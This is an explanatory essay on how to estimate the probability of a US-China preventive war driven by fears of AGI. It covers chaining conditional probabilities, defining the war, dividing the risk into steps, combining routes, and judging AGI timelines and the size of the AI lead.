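# Estimating the risk of AI-driven preventive war step by step

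## Preventive war, advanced AI and the multiplication of probabilities

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this reasoning behind many decisions for war over nearly three millennia. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could give governments a new reason to start such a war. If one country seemed about to build AGI, and its rival believed that the result would permanently settle the balance of power, the rival might attack while it still could.

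A chained estimate is one way to put a probability on AI-driven preventive war. The estimator splits the event into steps, gives each step a probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Nearly all the work is in choosing the steps and defending the numbers, which requires some idea of why states fight preventive wars.

### Fighting now for fear of later

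Levy sums up the logic of preventive war as "better now than later". A state sees a rival rising, fears the demands or the war that a stronger rival could bring, and uses force to weaken it while it can. Their immediate dispute is secondary. This logic partly motivated Japan's decision to fight Russia in 1904, because the trans-Siberian railway was about to give Russia much more reach in East Asia. It also partly motivated Israel's much smaller operation in 1981, a strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

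A preventive attack is any use of force or sabotage to stop a rival's rise, whether or not war follows. The term is wider than "preventive war" because it includes acts such as a single air raid. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means.

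Pre-emptive war differs from preventive war, though writers on AI often swap the terms. A state pre-empts when it thinks an attack on it is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. According to Levy, a pre-emptor does not want war but feels it has no choice, while a state with a preventive motive wants war soon because it expects to fight on worse terms later. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive" for a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence, which in Levy's terms would be preventive. The difference matters for an estimate because a state needs signs of an actual attack to pre-empt but can start a preventive war on a forecast alone.

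### Why a promise may not be enough

War between rational governments is a puzzle because fighting is costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that two problems chiefly prevent such settlements. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have reason to break it and no world authority can enforce it. Fearon attributes preventive war to the commitment problem.

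The model behind this has two states dividing a prize afresh in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts or fights; whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Call the rising state's chance of winning p₁ today and p₂ from tomorrow onwards, with p₂ the larger. Let c be the declining state's cost of fighting, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. Today the rising state can offer everything. It cannot stop itself from demanding more tomorrow, when it will be stronger, and both sides know that. So the declining state prefers war today whenever

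δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

or, roughly, whenever its coming loss of power is large relative to what a war would cost it.

Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of the effect. Let the rising state's chance of winning go from 0.4 to 0.8, let δ be 0.9, and let war cost the declining state as much as one period's whole prize. Fighting today is then worth 5 periods' prizes to the declining state. The most generous peace is worth 1.9: everything today, then a tenth of the prize in each later period. The rising state might sincerely wish to offer better, but nobody would have reason to believe it. Raise the cost of war above five periods' prizes, though, and the declining state prefers peace even if it gets nothing after today. (At that cost the inequality no longer applies, since it assumes a later demand short of the whole prize, and one has to compare the payoffs directly.)

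Fearon writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, rather than an invasion, and neither side misreads the other's intentions. Germany in 1914 is the historical example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Even in this case, Fearon concludes only that the preventive motive probably made war more likely in combination with other causes. Powell (2006) later showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can cause bargaining to fail in both preventive and pre-emptive wars.

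A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of territorial "compensation" this way.

### What advanced AI would add

AGI could cause a large, rapid shift in power, and some writers expect an extreme one. Their scenarios usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the leading state militarily. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define decisive advantage more strictly, requiring that the leader can get its way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could make this possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival government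 could act just because it feared such an advantage, and might accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought its state's survival was at stake.

A decisive advantage makes the commitment problem about as severe as it can be. A state that breaks a treaty ordinarily loses trade and allies, but Delaney points out that a state with a decisive advantage would, by definition, have nothing to fear from such penalties. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. Today's leaders may make a promise sincerely, but different people, or the same people with vastly more power, will decide whether to keep it.

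The best-known argument that rivals would act on this fear is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation. It might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work, and so give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. Rivals would then face a threat to their survival, because the leading state could dictate terms if it kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control.

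Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI projects are easy to damage. They describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage (such as tampering with training data) and open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave the centre open to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* has been criticised, for example in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which favours mutual restraint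 and resilience over threats of preventive war.

The argument implies a high probability of attack if a state makes an open bid for monopoly. It also implies that states that understand this will hold back from making the bid, which lowers the probability of the whole sequence. Much of the escalation ladder also falls short of what most people would call war, so the argument isn't quite a prediction of war. To see what it implies for the final probability, one has to consider each step separately.

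### Five steps and one rule

Levy can think of no historical case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war. Other things had to be in place, and a chain is a way of listing them. Mueller uses two: the AI race has to give leaders a motive for force, and deterrence has to fail. A finer division, with the *leading state* as the one that looks ahead in AI and the *lagging state* as the rival that fears being left behind, has five steps:

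1. AGI looks near.
2. One state looks clearly ahead.
3. The lagging state thinks the lead will prove decisive.
4. The lagging state has military options that could stop or seriously delay the leading state's programme.
5. The lagging state's leaders choose force.

Much of this concerns what decision-makers believe. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that their expectations of AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is really approaching. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack as one that is right. The last step, read literally, ends in a preventive attack, which could be as small as one act of sabotage. Anyone estimating the probability of war therefore has to word that step as a choice for war or add another step for escalation.

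The division into steps also fits the four factors named in a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the expected shift in power, how effective preventive action would be, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The expected shift belongs to the step about a decisive lead, and effectiveness belongs to the step about military options. Cost and inevitability affect the leaders' choice.

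The rule for combining steps is the chain rule of probability. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and each further step adds one more factor, the probability of that step given everything before it. Take a commuter over 1,000 winter mornings. The roads are icy on 200 of them. On 100 of those 200 mornings the bus runs late, and on 60 of those 100 the commuter misses a train. The chance of ice, a late bus and a missed train together is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%, which is just 60 mornings out of 1,000. The rule cannot fail here, because it only counts the same mornings in smaller and smaller groups.

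The rule doesn't require the events to be independent either, and in this example they plainly aren't. Suppose the bus also runs late on 40 of the 800 mornings without ice, so that it is late on 140 of all 1,000 mornings. Someone who multiplied by 0.14 instead of 0.5 would get under 2%, less than a third of the right answer. They would have used the unconditional probability of a late bus on any morning, when the rule requires the conditional probability of a late bus given ice.

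A chained estimate can go wrong in its numbers or in its choice of steps. The commuter's numbers show one kind of error. Another is the multiple-stage fallacy, which is splitting an event into many steps and giving each too low a probability. The choice of steps matters here because Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but relatively higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one to prevent it. The five steps leave out the likelier case, in which the attacker is the state that already has AGI. They also leave out a lagging state that attacks only because it expects the leader to lose control of its AI, which is half of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Even with perfect numbers, the five-step product therefore gives the probability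 of only one route to an AI-driven preventive attack, which is a lower bound on the probability of any such attack.

### What the estimate is for

Patell and Guest observe that writers differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range and Burdette near the bottom. Two people at opposite ends can find out where they disagree by each estimating the probability of every step in the chain; otherwise they could argue for a long time without learning this.

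Delaney, for example, thinks the probability that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage is above 50%. A commenter on the essay, who had spent time on the same question, puts it below 10%. If they agreed on everything else, and if governments' beliefs tracked these figures, their final estimates would differ at least fivefold, and discussing missile ranges or leaders' temperaments would not narrow the gap. But governments' beliefs may not track these figures, because both concern what superintelligence would actually do, while the chain depends on what the lagging state *thinks* it would do. The commenter addresses that question separately and expects governments to be sceptical.

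Fearon's recent chapter for Kreps and colleagues bears on the same step. Fearon argues there that AGI will not free any state from nuclear retaliation by a well-prepared rival. One can fully accept the logic of Fearon's 1995 paper on commitment problems and still think preventive war over AI unlikely, because the shift in power would be too small to cause it.

Breaking an argument into steps can help readers locate their disagreements even without probabilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for deterrence by sabotage into numbered premises and collects reasons for and against each. The first premise is that China expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) in American hands to disempower it. A reader who rejects that premise can turn directly to the reasons for and against it.

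Separating the risk into steps also helps identify where a policy could reduce it. Because the probabilities are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the result if the others stay the same, whether the cut is from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The best target is therefore the step whose probability a policy can reduce by the largest fraction, which may not be the step that looks most alarming. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. This targets the step concerning the lagging state's military options. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Their proposal mainly targets the choice to use force, so it could succeed even if rivals still believed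 that the advantage was coming.

Some policies affect several steps at once, making some more likely and others less. Delaney favours more openness about what the most advanced AI systems can do, arguing that shared knowledge makes bargains easier to strike, but concedes that a country which learned more about its rival's AI might become more frightened. On this account, openness lowers the probability that leaders choose force but might raise the probability that they think the lead is decisive. Whether it helps depends on which probability changes more.

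## Defining the war and choosing the steps

Two people who agree about every government's fears and weapons can still give very different probabilities for an AI-driven preventive war if they have different events in mind. An estimator therefore has to start with the last step, the war itself, and write down what would count as one, which states could fight it, by what date it would have to happen, and what it would mean for AI to have caused it.

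### What counts as the war

The mildest final event on offer is covert sabotage. Beyond that come an open strike on a data centre, a war that kills more than a set number of people, and the use of nuclear weapons. (Many datasets of wars set the number at 1,000 battle deaths.)

Some invented figures show how much this choice matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that fear of a rival's AI leads to some kind of preventive attack. Suppose also that of every 100 such attacks, 60 go no further than covert sabotage, 25 are open strikes that stop short of war, 12 become wars without nuclear weapons and 3 become nuclear wars.

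| Final event | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Any preventive attack, including covert sabotage | 10% |
| An open strike or anything worse | 4% |
| A war with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 1.5% |
| Nuclear use | 0.3% |

Two people who estimate the risk at 10% and 0.3% may hold exactly the same view of the world and differ only in how they define the war. In that case, the looser definition makes the estimate more than thirty times higher before anyone has judged how likely each step is.

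Covert sabotage is also an awkward final event because it is harder to confirm than a war with 1,000 battle deaths. The victim might mistake it for an accident, or recognise it and keep quiet, and then nobody could say whether the forecast had come true.

Published work doesn't always address the same event. In their 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash compare the chances of preventive *war* in different situations. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war improbable but compares the chances of preventive *attacks*, which could include much smaller operations. The numbered premises from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lead to a delay in AI development, not a war. Anyone using a judgement from this literature has to check which event it concerns.

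Most writers have the United States and China in mind. Widening the definition to any two states can only raise the probability, by an amount that is hard to guess. Even if the definition covers only the United States and China, the estimator has to decide whether an attack on a third country's territory counts. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so China could set back American AI by attacking factories there without firing on the United States.

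A longer time window also raises the result. If the risk were a constant 0.3% a year (again an invented figure), the total would be 1.5% over five years and 5.8% over twenty. But a constant risk is a poor model here, because the danger depends on AGI looking near. If that happens in the eighth year, a five-year window misses almost all of the danger and a ten-year window may catch most of it. The estimator should therefore set a closing date for the window and, for the first step, estimate the probability that AGI will look near by that date.

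### What it means for AI to cause a war

AI could help cause a war that nobody starts for preventive reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Automated warfare would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and states might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. An AI race would also add to existing tensions over Taiwan, making a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

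To include all of this, an estimator could compare the probability of war with what it would be if AI played no part. *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes a comparison of this kind for AI limited to particular tasks. It puts the likelihood of nuclear war over the next 30 years around 30% higher than it would be without those pathways. The figure is a personal view, offered in a sketch of possible research. The increase is relative, so if the chance without AI were a hypothetical 10%, the chance with AI would be 13%. AI would account for three of those thirteen percentage points, but no one could identify a particular war as part of that increase.

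A chain that ends in a decision by leaders needs a narrower test, and the natural one is motive: did they choose war because they feared the power that AGI would give a rival? That suggests a definition like this one:

*A war between the United States and China, with at least 1,000 battle deaths, that begins before the end of 2036 and that one of them chooses mainly because it fears the shift in power AGI would bring.*

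The word "mainly" leaves room for argument, since governments have mixed motives and often hide them, but it does settle some cases, including a recent near-miss.

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen) described an incident from that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. Military aircraft were already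 in the air, and personnel were preparing to board, when a closer review showed that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in *The Straits Times*. The claim that the false report "almost started a war" comes from CNN's sources. It may be right, but boarding a ship falls far short of 1,000 battle deaths, and nobody knows how China would have responded.

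If a war had followed, AI would have caused it in the everyday sense, because the boarding would not have happened without the chatbot's mistake. The definition above would still exclude it, since American forces were trying to stop a shipment of nuclear components and no one was acting on a forecast about AGI. The incident is good evidence that AI can introduce errors into a crisis between nuclear powers, which is one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues describe, but it gives almost no reason to raise the probability of any of the five steps.

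### What makes a good step

After defining the final event, the estimator can work backwards to the steps. The five-step chain ends in a preventive attack, so to meet the definition above it also needs the probability that an attack escalates to war. In the invented table, 15 of every 100 preventive attacks became wars, so the estimator would multiply the probability of an attack by 0.15.

Each step has to be necessary, which means that the final event can't happen by this route without it. Here is a list that fails:

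1. AGI looks near.
2. One state looks clearly ahead.
3. The leading state's government launches a national AGI project.
4. The lagging state thinks the lead will prove decisive.
5. The lagging state has military options.
6. The lagging state's leaders choose force.

The national project seems reasonable to include. As Rendall and colleagues note, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. But a private company's work could also alarm a rival. Patell and Guest cite research on the reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

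Suppose AGI looks near, one state is ahead, and the chance of a national project is then 30%. Let the chance of an attack be 5% with the project and 2% without it. The overall chance of an attack is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2%, or 2.9%. The faulty list gives 1.5% because it leaves out attacks that happen without a national project. The estimator can either remove the national-project step or keep it and include both branches.

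A step also fails if an earlier one already contains it, as here:

1. AGI looks near.
2. One state looks clearly ahead.
3. The lagging state thinks the lead will prove decisive.
4. The lagging state expects to lose the ability to defend itself.
5. The lagging state has military options.
6. The lagging state's leaders choose force.

A government that expects the lead to prove decisive already expects, by definition, to become defenceless, so the fourth step has a conditional probability of 1. The extra step is harmless if the estimator writes 1. But an estimator who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence might give both the third and fourth steps 0.2 for that reason, making their product 0.04 when it should be 0.2. Estimators can catch this error by asking what could still make a step fail once all the earlier steps have happened. If the earlier steps rule out every possible cause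 of failure, the step should be removed.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The first two doubts belong in the step about a decisive lead. An estimator can split that step in two but shouldn't also keep the original, because that would count the same doubts twice. The five-step list covers the third doubt in the step about the leaders' choice. If an estimator gives it a separate step, the estimate of that choice must assume that the leaders already expect the United States to threaten their country's survival, so the probability that they use force should be higher.

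The steps should be ordered to make the probabilities easier to estimate. The chain rule gives the same product in any order if every conditional probability is right, but it is much easier to judge how likely frightened leaders are to attack than how likely leaders who attacked are to have been frightened. The order needn't be chronological. China and the United States had missiles long before AGI was a concern, but whether those missiles are a useful option depends on what they would have to stop and how soon, so that step can come later.

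Finally, someone looking back should be able to tell whether a step happened. "Tensions over AI increase" is too vague because almost anything would satisfy it. "The lagging state thinks the lead will prove decisive" is better, but it describes a belief, so the estimator should decide in advance what would count as evidence of it, perhaps speeches, strategy papers or leaked assessments. Such evidence is imperfect because governments both conceal and exaggerate their fears.

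### When the leading state attacks

Even a well-made list of steps describes only one route to war. The five steps apply only when the attacker is behind, so they don't cover an attack by the state that is ahead.

The four factors that Import AI quotes come from Burdette and Demelash, writing for RAND. They are the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether conflict seems inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the benefits of getting there first will last. If AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that was behind might feel it had time to catch up.

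An AGI project that depended on a few huge data centres would offer better targets than one spread across many hardened sites. In the framework, "conflict" includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never attacks.

Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to military action. Based on these scenarios, they judge that war is improbable, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly.

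The low absolute probability makes sense given how much leaders would have to believe. In the study's starkest case, they think that AGI will leave them permanently defenseless against enemies who want to destroy them, and that force can prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Leaders would need unusual confidence to believe the second claim when the rival has nuclear weapons.

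There are plausible reasons for the ranking as well. In Fearon's model, the state that attacks is the one about to decline, and a state with a monopoly on AGI has a great deal to lose when a rival catches up. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would be harder for a government that had already seen AGI at work. AGI might also have given that government better weapons and defences. On the other hand, a state with a monopoly is less desperate than one that is falling behind, and it could try to stay ahead by spending more on research.

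The early nuclear age offers some precedents for a leading power's temptation to attack a rival that is catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case.

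*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on how states might respond to an AGI race, treats the two situations as separate questions. What would American or Chinese leaders do if the other side seemed about to win? And what would they do if they had won and then faced a challenge to their new dominance? A chain for the second situation could run as follows:

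1. One state gets AGI before anyone else.
2. A rival looks able to follow soon.
3. The leading state thinks that the rival's AGI would put it in serious danger.
4. The leading state has military options that could stop or seriously delay the rival's programme.
5. The leading state's leaders choose force.

Several of these steps resemble those in the other chain, but the numbers from that chain don't apply here because the leading state would be attacking a different country's data centres, with different weapons, and would fear a different kind of loss.

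### Adding the routes together

Once each route has a probability, the estimator has to combine them. If two routes exclude each other, their probabilities add:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Suppose the lagging state's route has a probability of 1% and the leading state's route 1.5%. Both figures are invented, though ranking the leading state's route higher follows Burdette and Demelash. If each route means that this state is the *first to choose war* within the window, only one of them can happen, so the probabilities add up to 2.5%. The definition should refer to choosing war rather than firing first, because a state that wants a preventive war may manoeuvre its rival into starting it. German leaders did something like this in 1914, when they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

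If both routes could happen, adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. For independent routes, the estimator can work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With the same two figures, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.985, or 2.485%. The difference from 2.5% is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The gap matters only when the probabilities are large. For example, two independent routes at 40% each give 64%, while simple addition would give 80%.

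Independence is a strong assumption for these routes, since both need AGI to arrive or at least to look near. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, and each route then has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the other. Each route has a 40% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 48%, rather than the 64% found by treating the two 40% chances as independent. The easiest way to avoid this error is to put the shared step first and split the chain after it. In the smaller example, a 50% chance that AGI looks near, followed by a 2% chance of one route and a 3% chance of the other, again gives 2.5%. Alternatively, the estimator can judge each later route on the assumption that none of the earlier ones has happened. The formula is then exact whether or not the routes are independent.

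The same arithmetic applies to AI risks in general. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war alongside other dangers, such as the misuse of AGI that does what its owners want, and argue that several independent risks make a catastrophe more probable than any one of them would. Someone estimating the risk of preventive war can likewise add routes, such as one in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to lose control of its AI. That route would need a wider definition than the one above, which mentions only the shift in power. Accidental wars, like the one the chatbot's mistake might have started, would need an even wider definition, and adding them to the 2.5% would give the probability of a different event.

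## Judging whether AGI looks near and one state looks ahead

In the first step of the chain, some government comes to believe, before the window closes, that AGI is near. Forecasters rarely publish a probability for this, so the estimator has to derive one from their forecast dates for the arrival of AGI. In the worked figures below, AGI looks near once the lagging state's leaders expect it within five years and plan on that basis, and the window closes at the end of 2036, as in the earlier definition of the war.

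### What the forecasters are predicting

Forecasts from late 2026 seem to disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are about different things. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, published when his figure was still 50%, describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expected "full AGI", which can also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

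Demis Hassabis, another founder of the lab, uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI, a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a forecast of two to three years, which from October 2026 means roughly 2028 or 2029. His forecast earlier in the year was three to five years. Adding Legg's three to six years to the end of 2027 gives 2030 to 2033, so Legg may expect the same sort of system later than Hassabis does.

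Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gives even odds that "full automation" will arrive by 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That is presumably the hardest of the three targets, since it would include physical work. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in the discussion, puts that chance above 50%.

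Company insiders' recent forecasting record is decent, though they have reasons to talk up their products. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which is very uncertain, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. Even the slow end of that range falls in 2035, inside the window.

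### From an arrival date to a government's belief

Erdil's median is useful for showing how arrival and belief differ. Treat full automation as AGI, which makes the test stricter than it needs to be, and assume that the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens. The median is 14 years away, so the probability of arrival within the ten-year window is

1 − 0.5^(10/14) ≈ 39%

But leaders who expected AGI in 2040 would already think it near in 2035. AGI that arrives by the end of 2041 could look near within the window, so the relevant period is 15 years and the probability rises to 52%.

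A government might still overlook an AGI that is coming, or expect one that isn't. If "coming" means arriving by the end of 2041, then

P(looks near) = P(coming) × P(noticed, if coming) + P(not coming) × P(false alarm, if not coming)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the government would recognize that AGI is coming in 80% of the cases where it is, and wrongly conclude that it is coming in 40% of the others. An estimator who starts from Erdil's 52% gets 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.4, or 61%, for this step. One who shares Hassabis's view and starts from 95% gets 78%. Their estimates for this step differ by only 17 percentage points, although their estimates of the chance that AGI arrives differ by 43. With a window this long, learning more about how governments form their beliefs may improve the estimate more than settling when AGI will arrive.

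There are signs that leaders in China, the likelier lagging state, could be slow to notice AGI approaching. Kyle Chan told the US House committee on China in written testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and services. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not its guiding aim. It also warns that AGI may not emerge as a discrete or observable event. A commenter on Delaney's essay expects that even superintelligence would mostly look like a benign commercial product while its military uses grew slowly and out of sight.

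Opinions can also shift quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes a change of view over about three months, from thinking superintelligence was at least most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030. A podcaster can change position more easily than a government, but officials in Beijing have access to the same evidence that persuaded Patel, including AI's progress in mathematics.

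Some prominent people think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. An estimator who accepts such a loose standard can set the probability of the first step to 1, but must then lower the probabilities of later steps, because a government could agree with Huang and feel no threat. The first step is useful only if "AGI" means a system that could plausibly alarm a rival.

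### How large the gap is

The second step requires the lagging state to believe its rival has a clear lead. "Clear" could mean three months or three years, so the estimator has to pick a threshold. Here it means the lagging state's leaders expect to reach AGI at least a year after their rival.

The American lead in 2026 has been shorter than that. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

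The lead nearly disappears when measured in test scores. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (MeriTalk, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Both kinds of measurement can be right, because when the leading models score close together near the top of a test, a rival a few points behind may still need most of a year to gain those points. Time is the better measure for this chain, since the lagging state worries about who gets to AGI first.

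The *perceived* gap can change within days. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the AI race as reset overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. About a week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the frontier at hacking. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. A defence ministry would presumably care more about the hacking result than the coding one. UK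 AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the new results fit that pattern.

### What widens or closes the gap

By late November 2026, the US lead over China looked likely to grow. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where they had been able to use Nvidia processors without importing them. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now have to wait until 2027. Ahmed's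 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. US policy has also worked in the opposite direction, since Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China (CNAS, *Sharper*, 2026).

Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. One of The Business Times' sources said that better American safeguards partly explain Z.AI's delay. Developers can only distill a model that answers their questions, so they cannot distill one that an American company keeps to itself.

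Theft has no such limit, because anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. A successful theft could erase a lead overnight, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model and build on it. If the theft stayed secret, the leading state would still believe it was ahead, and only its rival would know that the lead was gone.

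Publishing a model's weights affects the gap between American and Chinese AI differently depending on which side does it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, so American agencies can study the model as closely as they like. This helps them measure the gap but doesn't close it. If an American company published the weights of its best model, Chinese developers would catch up with that model at once.

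### What a rival can see

Data centres are hard to hide because construction, power supplies and large purchases of chips leave traces. Delaney notes that analysts can estimate their capacity from satellite images and public information, but that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms they are running or what the resulting AI can do. A better training method may leave no trace at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes, according to a Fudan University summary of the AI Index.

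The hidden part of AI progress could matter most just as one state was pulling ahead. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more chips. Satellite images would not reveal this progress, because the buildings would look the same.

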